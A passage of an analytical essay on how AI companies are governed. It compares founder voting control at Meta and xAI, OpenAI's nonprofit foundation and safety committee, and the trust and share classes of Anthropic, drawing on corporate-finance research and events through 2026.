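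Outside shareholders haven't shown much interest in AI safety either. At the same meeting where they overwhelmingly backed equal votes, they voted on proposals for a report on Meta's use of data in AI and an assessment of the privacy risks of its chatbots. Assuming again that Zuckerberg voted against both, the proposals won about 33% and 21% of the other votes, so they would have failed even without his opposition. These proposals concerned data rather than catastrophic risks, so they are only indirect evidence, but they give little reason to expect that equal votes would make Meta more cautious.

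The case for founder control depends on the founder wanting caution, because voting control works equally well against pressure to slow down and pressure to speed up. In October 2025, Meta lost $214 billion in market value because investors were worried about its spending on AI, according to the pension fund's proposal. Zuckerberg didn't need their approval to continue.

### How founders have used their control

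Google's withdrawal from China is one of the better examples of a founder giving up profit on principle. In 2010, Google stopped censoring its Chinese search results, which effectively ended its search business there. Brin reportedly pushed for the decision, and the founders had the votes to protect it. But Google later worked on Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, while the same two founders still controlled the company. It abandoned the project after employees and politicians protested.

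In a more recent example, ETV Bharat reported in September 2026 that Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. Defenders of founder control would predict such a delay, but the account comes from Zuckerberg, who was using it to argue that the industry didn't need a general slowdown. It also doesn't show that shareholders had wanted an earlier release, so his special votes may have made no difference. OpenAI had no founder who controlled its shareholder votes, and it still cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

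xAI's record is worse. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it joined other companies in promising to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025. It published a draft that applied only to future models and said a revised version would follow within three months. That deadline passed in May, and the final version came out in August. In July, xAI had released Grok 4, then its most capable model, without the usual report on safety testing. It published one about six weeks later.

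A legal commitment to a public purpose also offers little protection if the founder it is meant to restrain has enough votes to remove it. Musk's control made it easy for xAI to drop such a commitment. The company began as a Nevada public benefit corporation, but CNBC reported in August 2025 that it had given up that status by May 2024.

In January 2026, users were generating sexualised images of real people, including children, with Grok. xAI first restricted image generation to paying users, then blocked sexualised edits of images of real people. By then, regulators in several countries had opened investigations, and Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok. Governments could pressure Musk in ways shareholders couldn't.

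Founder-controlled companies don't all behave alike. In 2025, xAI signed the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, while Meta rejected the whole Code. That July, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, graded seven AI companies. It gave Google DeepMind a C−, and xAI and Meta a D. OpenAI and Anthropic, which had no founder with majority control at the time, got a C and a C+. These grades fit the view that founder control is bad for safety, but there are too few companies to separate the effect of voting control from the founders' own views.

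Founder control can also prevent a company from creating an independent check. DeepMind's leaders spent years seeking more autonomy from Google after it bought the company in 2014. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that they had proposed a legal structure like those used by nonprofits, because they thought a single company shouldn't control powerful AI. Google refused. A parent company without controlling founders might well have refused too, but at Alphabet the other shareholders didn't have enough votes to reverse the decision.

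### What research on dual-class companies has found

*Extreme Governance* (2010), by Paul Gompers, Joy Ishii and Andrew Metrick, covers US dual-class companies from 1995 to 2002. About 6% of listed companies were dual-class, and their insiders held on average roughly 60% of the votes and 40% of the economic stake. Because insiders' votes and economic stakes differed, the researchers could estimate the effect of each separately. Companies were worth more when insiders had a larger economic stake and less when insiders had more votes.

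An example shows why the gap between votes and ownership might matter. Suppose a project would cost Meta $10 billion and give Zuckerberg a personal benefit he values at $2 billion. With his 13.5% stake, he would bear only $1.35 billion of the loss, for a net gain of $650 million. If he owned 60% of the shares, the project would cost him $6 billion and he would reject it.

The study doesn't prove that special votes lower a company's value, because founders who expect trouble may be more likely to keep control. The researchers tried to correct for this with factors that predict whether a company adopts dual-class shares but shouldn't otherwise affect its value, such as whether the company bears the founder's name. The estimates were similar but statistically weaker.

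A company's age seems to explain part of the disagreement about whether dual-class shares help or harm. *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*, by Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste, first circulated in 2018, compared dual-class companies with similar single-class ones. The dual-class companies were worth more on average when they listed, but the advantage disappeared after about six to nine years, and they later tended to be worth less. The gap between the controllers' share of the votes and their economic stake also widened as the companies aged.

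Ritter's figures on early performance are consistent with this. He found that shares in dual-class technology companies listed since 1980 beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while single-class technology companies trailed by 2.4 points. Investors may have good reason to trust a founder at the start. Google listed in 2004 and Meta in 2012, so both are well past the age at which the average advantage disappears. Both are among the most valuable companies in the world, so the average is a weak guide to how a particular founder will do.

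These studies all measure what a company is worth to its shareholders, which can be a poor guide to public safety. If a company released a model early, earned $20 billion from it and caused $100 billion of damage to people who couldn't sue, its shares might rise. A founder who prevented the release would look like a bad manager by this measure. The studies give some reason to think that controllers with small stakes pursue their own aims at others' expense, but those aims could include caution.

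### Expiry dates on special votes

Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel argue in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017) that extra voting rights should expire. A founder's skills may suit a young company better than the one it becomes 20 years later. The founder may also sell shares over time, and so bear less of the cost of mistakes.

Bebchuk and Kastiel don't expect founders to give up control voluntarily, even when that would benefit the company. If giving all Meta shares equal votes raised the company's value by 5%, or $75 billion, Zuckerberg would gain about $10 billion. He would still refuse the change if control were worth more to him than that. They therefore propose that founders' extra votes expire after a fixed period, such as ten years, unless shareholders unconnected with the founder vote to extend them.

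There is some evidence for putting an expiry date on founders' special votes. In 2018, Robert Jackson, then a member of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, compared 157 dual-class companies that had listed over the previous 15 years. Seven or more years after listing, those with permanent special votes were worth significantly less than those whose special votes had an expiry date. But founders who accept an expiry date may differ in other ways from those who refuse one.

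One defense of founder control is that investors knew what they were buying. Zohar Goshen and Assaf Hamdani argue in *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* (2016) that an entrepreneur may have a valuable plan that outsiders can't yet judge, and needs secure control to carry it out. Investors who dislike the terms can pay less or stay away. This is a good answer to a shareholder who complains about a bad bargain, but not to the public, who didn't agree to the bargain and may suffer if the plan involves an unsafe AI system.

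Jill Fisch and Steven Davidoff Solomon object in *The Problem of Sunsets* (2019) that any fixed date for ending a founder's voting control is arbitrary. A founder about to lose control might also sell the company or rush a project to completion. With AI, that could mean releasing a model before new directors could stop it. Fisch and Davidoff Solomon prefer tying expiry to events, such as the founder's death or departure, or a fall in the founder's stake below a set level.

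CII recommends that special voting rights expire within seven years, but SpaceX's have no expiry date, as National Law Review points out. If Meta's ten-vote shares ever carry less than half of the votes, its directors will start to serve staggered three-year terms, with only a third of the seats up for election each year. This would protect the people in charge, because a new majority would need at least two annual meetings to replace most of the board.

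For AI safety, the main limitation of putting an expiry date on a founder's extra voting rights is that it returns power to ordinary shareholders, who could replace a cautious founder as easily as a reckless one.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Zuckerberg did create the Oversight Board, which has power over one part of his company. It began taking cases in October 2020 and reviews Meta's decisions to remove or keep posts on its platforms. Meta has promised to obey the board's orders to restore or remove a post unless doing so could break the law. The board can also recommend policy changes, which Meta must respond to publicly but can reject.

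Meta took some steps to protect the Oversight Board's independence. It put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to fund the board and added $150 million in 2022. The trustees can remove members for breaking the board's code of conduct, but not for their decisions. Meta, the trustees and the board must all agree to any change to the board's charter. These protections are stronger than those of most outside AI evaluators, whose access can end when their agreement does.

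Meta's Oversight Board says the company has consistently followed its rulings on individual posts. In December 2025, the board counted about 75% of its more than 300 recommendations as implemented. That is a respectable record, although a small change in wording counts as much toward that percentage as a major change in policy.

In 2023, Meta's Oversight Board ordered the company to remove a video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence. It also recommended suspending his accounts for six months. Meta removed the video because the order was binding, but it was free to reject the recommendation and declined to suspend him.

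The board also depends on Meta for information. In 2021, press reports based on leaked documents revealed the extent of a programme called cross-check, which gave prominent users special treatment when they broke the rules. The board said Meta hadn't been fully forthcoming with it about the programme. The board can also examine only a tiny share of disputes. In 2023, it received about 400,000 appeals and issued just over 50 decisions.

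The Oversight Board's power doesn't extend to Meta's most important choices. In January 2025, Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and relaxed its rules on hateful speech. The board couldn't veto either change. In April, it criticised Meta for acting "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure", and a pension fund later quoted those words to Meta's shareholders.

The Oversight Board has ruled on AI-generated images that users posted, but it has no say over whether Meta trains or releases an AI model. Zuckerberg could set up a similar body for AI and promise to follow its rulings on releases. The Oversight Board's record suggests he might keep such a promise in most cases. But he would decide which decisions the body could review, and if he later ignored a ruling, the body would have no votes to remove him or his directors.

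## OpenAI: a nonprofit with the power to appoint the board

Unlike Meta's Oversight Board, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI can appoint and remove the company's directors. In November 2023, the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and co-founder. Within five days he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him were leaving the board.

### The original design

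OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Training large models soon cost more than donors would give, so in 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money.

Investors in the subsidiary were entitled to a share of its profits up to a cap, which for the earliest investors was 100 times what they put in. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. Investors couldn't elect directors. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary and owed its duty to the mission. OpenAI warned investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". Only a minority of directors could have a financial stake in the subsidiary, and those who did couldn't vote when investors' interests might conflict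 with the mission.

Under this design, Altman couldn't have gained control by buying shares. But founders still had a lot of influence on the board. By November 2023 it had shrunk to six people, three of them founders: Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

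### Five days in November 2023

On Friday 17 November, Sutskever, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley voted to dismiss Altman and remove Brockman as board chair. They said in a public statement that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, learned of the decision minutes before the public did. Brockman resigned that evening.

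The next day, the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told staff that the board had acted because of a breakdown in communication, not because of wrongdoing or the company's financial, business, safety or security practices. Investors and senior staff spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return.

On Sunday night, the board instead replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Within hours, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft.

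On Monday, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join Altman and Brockman at Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. The letter said that Microsoft had promised jobs for everyone. Sutskever signed it too, and wrote publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions.

Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced a deal. Altman would return as chief executive, though not yet as a director, and would accept an investigation into what had happened. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley would leave the board. D'Angelo would stay, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, would join him.

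The law firm WilmerHale carried out the investigation, and OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. According to the summary, WilmerHale concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. The firm attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety or finances. Altman rejoined the board that month.

Toner gave a fuller account in a podcast two months later. She said that the board had learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter, that Altman had not told directors he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. In 2025, Sutskever testified that before the dismissal he had written the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying.

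### Why the dismissal failed

The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but OpenAI could then lose most of what made it valuable. Its researchers could resign, and it trained its models on Microsoft's computers. Microsoft also had a licence to use OpenAI's technology, so it could have continued the work with OpenAI's former staff. If the directors had refused to reinstate Altman, they might have been left with a company that had few employees and no investor willing to fund it.

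Staff also had money at stake. Investors were preparing to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale in doubt. A careful board might also have worried that a mass move to Microsoft would be worse for safety, because the same people would build the same technology without a nonprofit in charge.

The board may instead have failed because it prepared for the firing poorly and explained it badly. It had no permanent successor ready, didn't prepare Microsoft, and gave employees no evidence even after they asked for it. Staff who heard only that Altman hadn't been candid had little reason to side with directors they barely knew. If the board had published specific charges on the first day, some employees might have been willing to stay. The employees' threat to leave may also have been partly a bluff, since signing a letter is much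 easier than giving up OpenAI shares for a job at Microsoft.

Both explanations are probably partly right. Better communication might not have been enough, because Sutskever had compiled much of the evidence himself and still switched sides when the company seemed about to collapse. But the board's silence made it easy for everyone else to unite behind Altman. A written finding from a respected outside auditor might have helped, because the directors could have shown it to staff and investors, but it would not have removed the financial reasons staff and investors had to want him back.

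Toner and McCauley argued in *The Economist* in May 2024 that self-governance can't reliably withstand the pressure to make a profit, and that governments need to regulate AI companies.

### The 2025 restructuring

Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* traces OpenAI's restructuring effort back to Altman's dismissal and return. In December 2024, the company proposed that the nonprofit give up control. According to Not for Private Gain, a campaign against the plan, OpenAI would have become a typical public benefit corporation (PBC), alongside a separate charity with no explicit connection to AI safety.

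The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, had authority over the nonprofit. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control after "engagement and prompting" by the two offices. The company also had a strong reason to settle, because SoftBank's approval of a $22.5 billion investment depended on the restructuring, according to SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025).

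OpenAI completed the change on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. OpenAI's *Our structure* says that the Foundation started with 26% of the shares, worth about $130 billion, while Microsoft had roughly 27% and employees and other investors had the remaining 47%. Investors' profits are no longer capped, and all of them now own ordinary stock that rises with the company's value. The Foundation also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares, which becomes valuable if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

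The Foundation controls the company through special "Class N" shares, not through its 26% stake. These shares give it the sole right to appoint the company's directors, and it can remove them at any time. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or sell itself. Unlike Meta's special shares, which protect a founder from other shareholders, the Class N shares would prevent even a founder who bought most of OpenAI's ordinary shares from choosing the board.

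However, the memorandum leaves the Foundation's board free to give up the Class N shares. The board must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before agreeing to weaken the shares' rights. The notice gives the state time to go to court, but the memorandum doesn't give it a veto.

The Foundation also has a financial reason to avoid halting a profitable product. At the October 2025 valuation, a 10% fall in the company's value would cost the Foundation $13 billion. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) promised that the Foundation would spend an initial $25 billion on health and protecting society from AI's risks. A director could sincerely believe that this money would do more good than delaying a product as a precaution.

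### Two boards with mostly the same members

When the restructuring took effect, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. So if the company's board made a reckless decision, the Foundation directors who would have to overrule it would mostly be the same people who made it.

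OpenAI says the overlap avoids "fragmented governance". Directors who serve on both boards at least know what the company is doing, which the old board had trouble finding out if Toner's account is right. California requires them to attend yearly training on their separate duties, but one of the trainers is the company's own chief compliance officer.

Critics doubt that the Foundation will ever act against the business. One of them, Weissman, calls its control "illusory" because there is no evidence that the nonprofit has ever imposed its values on the for-profit (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The old board tried to assert itself in 2023, but the outcome supports his point.

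David Vélez, who founded the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the financial company BNY, joined both boards in July 2026. Both had worked at Goldman Sachs. In September, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to its own board only. If nobody else has left or moved since June, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors now serve on both boards.

Christiano is unusually worried about AI for a director of an AI company. He wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that there was a meaningful risk of a catastrophic loss of control "in the very near term", and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and now advises the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will recuse himself from all OpenAI matters and all model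 evaluations.

### The committee that can stop a release

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. According to OpenAI (2024), four directors, including Altman, led the committee, which could only make recommendations to the full board. In September 2024, Altman left the committee, Kolter became its chair, and it gained the authority to delay a release.

The 2025 agreements strengthened the committee's position. It belongs to the Foundation, and its chair can't be a director of the company. He can, however, attend all the company's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors. The committee can require the company to reduce a risk, and can halt a release even if the model is within the company's risk thresholds, which may be too loose.

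Halting a release is also a much smaller step than dismissing a chief executive. It gives staff less reason to leave, and the committee can reverse it when the company fixes the problem, so it might succeed where the 2023 dismissal failed. But the agreements explicitly mention only halting releases, and OpenAI's worst incidents of 2026 happened during evaluations and training. The committee oversees model development, so it could probably demand safeguards there too, but it is less clear whether it could order the company to stop training a model.

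It is unclear whether the committee has ever used its power. When the Associated Press asked Kolter in November 2025, he declined to say, citing confidentiality. *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a summary of a TechCrunch article, reports that Kolter had not commented publicly on the company's recent safety incidents and that the committee has the final say on releases such as GPT-6 Astra. If so, the committee allowed Astra's release despite the shortened outside testing.

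It is unclear whether the committee used its power when OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* attributes the decision to the company. The committee may have ordered it, or managers may have made it themselves, perhaps because they expected the committee to object. If so, the committee's power influenced the decision without being used.

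OpenAI could answer this without revealing any secrets if it published each year how many releases the committee reviewed, how many it delayed and how often it required changes.

### What outsiders can check

The table lists the main conditions from the two attorneys general.

| Condition | State | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| The Foundation appoints the company's directors | Both | The company's charter and the names of its directors |
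| Directors consider only the mission in safety and security decisions | Both | The rule, but not what directors actually considered |
| The committee can halt a release | Both | The rule, but not how the committee uses it |
| The committee's chair stays off the company's board | Both | Fully |
| A second director serves only the Foundation within a year | Both, in different words | Fully, but the wording is open to dispute |
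| Most of the company's directors are independent | California | Their jobs and known interests; the company's board decides who counts as independent |
| The company reports publicly each year on its progress toward the mission | California | Whether it publishes the report, and what the report contains |
| Directors and managers meet the attorney general's office regularly | California | Nothing, unless someone discloses the meetings |
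| The Foundation gives advance notice of major changes to governance | Both | Nothing, unless someone discloses the notice |

Outsiders can easily check who sits on which board, but they can't learn much from that about how the directors would behave in a crisis. They also can't check whether directors follow the rule to put safety ahead of profit. The rule is hard to apply when a decision affects both safety and sales, such as whether to give an AI agent access to users' email. If the directors treat that decision as a commercial question, they may weigh shareholders' interests as well.

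Christiano's appointment satisfies Delaware's condition but may not satisfy California's. Delaware required that, within a year, at least two Foundation directors not sit on the company's board, and he and Kolter don't. California required "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director", in addition to Kolter, to serve only on the Foundation's board. If "current" refers to October 2025, when OpenAI signed the memorandum, an existing director had to give up a seat on the company's board, so appointing Christiano wasn't enough. If it means anyone who is a director at the deadline, he qualifies. California could reasonably accept him, since he adds expertise and has no seat on the company's board to protect.

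The attorneys general can find out more than the public can. California's attorney general can meet members of a Foundation committee twice a year and senior company staff every quarter, and can take disputes to a court in San Francisco. The memorandum sets no fines. Not for Private Gain quotes Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, as saying her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom". Enforcement depends on two elected officials with many other responsibilities.

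### Musk's lawsuit and the planned share listing

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, sued to enforce OpenAI's original mission. He accused OpenAI of breaching a charitable trust and enriching itself unjustly. *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) puts his claim at $150 billion.

On 18 May 2026, a nine-person advisory jury unanimously found that Musk had brought both claims too late, and the judge adopted its verdict two days later. According to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, the verdict form required jurors to stop at that point, so they never considered whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. By mid-October, Musk had not yet formally appealed. His remaining claims mostly concern competition between AI companies, and the judge has appointed a mediator to seek a settlement of the whole case. Other nonprofits can therefore learn very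 little from the lawsuit about how far they can go in turning themselves into businesses.

OpenAI is also preparing to sell shares to the public. In June, Wehner reported in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (2026) that the company had confidentially filed a draft prospectus but hadn't decided when to list. In November, Brockman said he thought the listing would happen in 2027, according to ПРАЙМ's *Разработчик чат-бота ChatGPT OpenAI готов провести IPO в 2027 году* (2026).

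If OpenAI went public and the Foundation kept its Class N shares, public investors couldn't elect the company's directors. OpenAI would probably count as a controlled company and so qualify for exemptions from some stock-exchange rules. But California's memorandum requires a majority of independent directors and fully independent audit, pay and nominating committees, so OpenAI couldn't use the main exemptions without breaking its agreement with the state.

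A listing would help outsiders because OpenAI would have to describe the Foundation's powers in a public prospectus and could face lawsuits if it misled investors. But it could also make those powers harder to use. If the Foundation halted a major release, the share price would fall the same day, and every employee with shares would see what the decision had cost them. Microsoft would also have an alternative, because Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft has rights to OpenAI's technology through 2032, although it lost its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing.

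### Companies that foundations have owned for decades

Foundations have controlled large companies for a long time, especially in Denmark. The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns a little over a quarter of the drug company Novo Nordisk but has about three-quarters of the votes. The Carlsberg Foundation controls the brewer Carlsberg in a similar way.

Steen Thomsen, an economist at Copenhagen Business School, and Caspar Rose found in *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (2004) that listed Danish companies with foundation owners performed about as well as others. In *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), Thomsen and three co-authors found that foundation-owned companies change owners and managers less often, carry less debt and survive longer. This is good evidence that a company can prosper without shareholders who control the board.

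Danish foundations can also use their power successfully. In October 2025, the Novo Nordisk Foundation disagreed with the company's board about how many directors to replace. The chair and six independent directors stepped down, and the Foundation's chair became chair of the company's board. Staff who objected couldn't have taken Novo Nordisk's factories and patents to a competitor. But the Foundation wanted the company to respond faster to competition in weight-loss drugs, so the case doesn't show that a foundation would hold back a profitable product for the public's safety.

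Long-lived foundation-owned companies are a poor guide to OpenAI for other reasons too. Founders often donate a business after it has become profitable, so the companies in these studies had already survived their riskiest years. They can also grow slowly on their own profits, while OpenAI has repeatedly needed outside money. Even Carlsberg needed more money for acquisitions, so in 2007 its foundation dropped the charter's requirement to hold a majority of the brewer's shares and kept only the requirement to hold a majority of the votes.

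One result from this research may still apply to OpenAI. In *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (2021), Henry Hansmann and Thomsen found that Danish companies performed better financially when there was more distance between the foundation and the company's management, for example when different people sat on the two boards. This counts against OpenAI's argument that the business benefits from having mostly the same people on both boards, but it doesn't show that distance makes a company safer.

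## Anthropic: a trust that elects most directors and founders who hold most votes

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) has the right to elect four of the company's seven directors. None of the four people serving as trustees in October 2026 was a director, whereas at OpenAI most of the people who could overrule the board also sit on it. The trust's power to elect directors is a check on Anthropic's seven co-founders, who control most of the votes on nearly everything else that goes to shareholders.

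### Five classes of shares

Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and listed on Nasdaq on 19 November. CBS News reports that it raised a record $81.3 billion. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), the company sold about 980 million shares at $83 each, which valued the shares already issued at about $1.1 trillion. The buyers therefore got roughly 7% of the company.

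Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of shares.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The LTBT (one share) | Electing and removing a majority of directors | No |
| F | The co-founders' company, Founder LLC (one share) | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of the other directors | No |
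| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| A | The public, and anyone else with ordinary shares | The other 49.9%, at one vote per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |

Amazon and Google each own a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion, but their Class N shares give them almost no say in its elections. They also have influence as suppliers of its computing power, as Microsoft had at OpenAI in 2023. Class N shares generally become Class A shares when an unconnected buyer acquires them, so the buyer would gain votes that Amazon or Google did not have.

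Investors also lost a board seat because of the listing. Before it, holders of preferred shares elected one director, Yasmin Razavi. Founder LLC now has enough votes to choose every director the trust doesn't.

Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a controlled company. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* attributes this to the trust's power to elect most of the board, rather than to the founders' votes. The trust, which is meant to improve Anthropic's governance, therefore also lets the company skip some governance rules. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board has a safety and risk committee, and that Daniela Amodei, the company's president and chair, sits on the committee that nominates directors. Nasdaq's rules normally leave nominations to independent directors.

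### How the founders' share works

Zuckerberg would lose his majority at Meta if he sold enough shares. The Class F share's majority doesn't depend on how many shares the founders own. It carries about 1.004 votes (0.501/0.499) for every Class A vote, so if Anthropic issues another billion Class A shares, the Class F share gains slightly more than a billion votes.

The seven founders together own about 1.7 billion Class A shares, including some stock options, according to the holdings listed in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. That is roughly 13% of the shares issued, and each founder's stake was worth about $20 billion at the offer price. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. If they do, they would own less than 3% of the company and still cast at least 50.1% of the votes. Lichtenberg reports that a founder could give away 98% and still have a say over the Class F share.

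No single founder controls Anthropic in the way Musk controls SpaceX. Each of the seven founders has one vote within Founder LLC, and Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four can direct the Class F share. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela therefore need the votes of two other founders to reach a majority. Some decisions require more than a simple majority.

If the founders can't reach a majority, the Class F share generally votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares. Outside shareholders can decide a general vote only when the founders are divided. Suppose three founders support a proposal, three oppose it and one abstains. If Class A holders vote 60% to 40% in favour, the Class F share also splits 60–40 and the proposal passes.

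The Class F share ends once Founder LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days. Libnanews' *Anthropic* adds that the company then waits another 450 days before taking the share back without payment. If so, founder control could continue for about 18 months after most of the founders had left. Even before then, two founders could hold that control, since they would be a majority if only three members remained.

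Once the Class F share is gone, Class A holders will elect the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. KSL reports that directors will then serve staggered terms, which would stop a new majority of shareholders from replacing them all at once. The trust can elect most of the board for as long as the Class T share exists, and that share has no expiry date.

### What the trust can do to the chief executive

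The trust can't dismiss anyone who works at Anthropic. A company spokesperson said so in December 2023 in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* finds no such power in the prospectus. It has to act through the directors it elects, who could dismiss the chief executive by four votes to three. If they refused, the trust could remove them and elect others.

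This would probably be slow. Anthropic's directors owe their duties to the company, so they can't simply take orders from the trust. A chief executive who saw the trust replacing directors would have time to rally staff and investors, as Altman did in 2023.

In early October 2026, the trust's directors couldn't have won a vote against the directors elected by shareholders. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that one of the trust's four seats had been empty since May, leaving three directors elected by the trust and three by shareholders. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest, so he could have decided a tied vote on whether to release a model. He would presumably have had a conflict in a vote on his own dismissal, but the trust's three directors still wouldn't have had a majority of the six.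 The trust could have changed this at any time by filling the seat.

When all its seats are filled, the trust has more influence over safety than readers might expect given the founders' 50.1% of the votes, because the board makes decisions about models and management. Delaware law generally requires both the board and the shareholders to approve mergers and charter changes, so the trust's directors and the founders can each block a sale of Anthropic, but neither can complete one alone.

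loops also reports that the company has to tell the trust in advance about certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. Advance notice could be very useful if the trustees have time to respond before the transfer.

The LTBT has less of a financial conflict of interest than the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in the company it controls. The LTBT would lose no money if Anthropic's value fell, because its share has no claim on profits and its trustees are supposed to have no financial stake in the company. This removes one reason to let a dangerous product through, but it doesn't give the trustees a reason to oppose the company.

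### Who can change the trust

Shareholders who wanted to weaken the trust could try to change its Class T share or the trust itself. Changing the share looks difficult. loops found that under the charter in force before the listing, converting it to ordinary stock required the trust's consent and a supermajority of several classes of shares. Nothing in that charter let other shareholders override the trust.

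Changing the trust itself may be easier. When Anthropic announced the trust in September 2023, it said that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could alter the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic described this as a failsafe for an experimental design, which is reasonable, since a badly designed trust that couldn't be fixed could do lasting damage. But it didn't say how large the supermajority had to be, only that the requirement would rise as the trust gained power. As of early October 2026, neither the trust agreement nor a voting agreement that might limit how the trust chooses directors was public.

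The size of the majority needed to change the trust matters more now that the founders start with 50.1%. If the change required two-thirds of all general votes, the founders would need about a third of the Class A votes, some of which they own. If it required 85%, they would need about 70%. These thresholds are only illustrations, and the real rule might count each class separately or leave out the Class F share.

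The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The cover of the prospectus confirms that employees have their own class of shares with votes on "certain limited matters", but it doesn't list those matters or mention a way to override the trust. His reading is plausible and fits what Anthropic said in 2023, but the cover alone doesn't establish it.

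If Mowshowitz is right, employees can protect the trust from the founders by withholding their votes, but they might not do so. Most of OpenAI's staff sided with Altman in 2023, and Anthropic's employees also own shares that could lose value if the trust stopped a profitable release. On the other hand, some of them joined the company because of its safety mission. A listed company would struggle to keep secret a vote to remove the trust's powers, and the embarrassment might deter the founders even if they had enough votes.

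Critics also worried about a clause that lets the company, and groups of long-standing shareholders with large enough holdings, enforce the trust agreement. The clause is probably less alarming than it sounds. In most trusts, the beneficiaries can sue a trustee who breaks the rules. The LTBT serves a purpose instead of particular people, so someone else needs the right to sue.

Under the rules Anthropic has described, existing trustees elect new ones, and each serves a one-year term. This keeps the founders from choosing trustees who favor them, but it also means that no outside body can easily replace trustees who do too little.

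### The trust's record since 2023

The trust gained its powers slowly. In December 2023, it elected one of Anthropic's five directors and expected eventually to elect three. The board later grew to seven, and by May 2026 the trust had filled four of the seats:

- Jay Kreps, co-founder of the software company Confluent
- Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix
- Chris Liddell, a former Microsoft executive and White House official
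- Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis

Kreps resigned that month, presumably because of a conflict of interest, according to loops. The trust still hadn't replaced him on 7 October, more than four months later.

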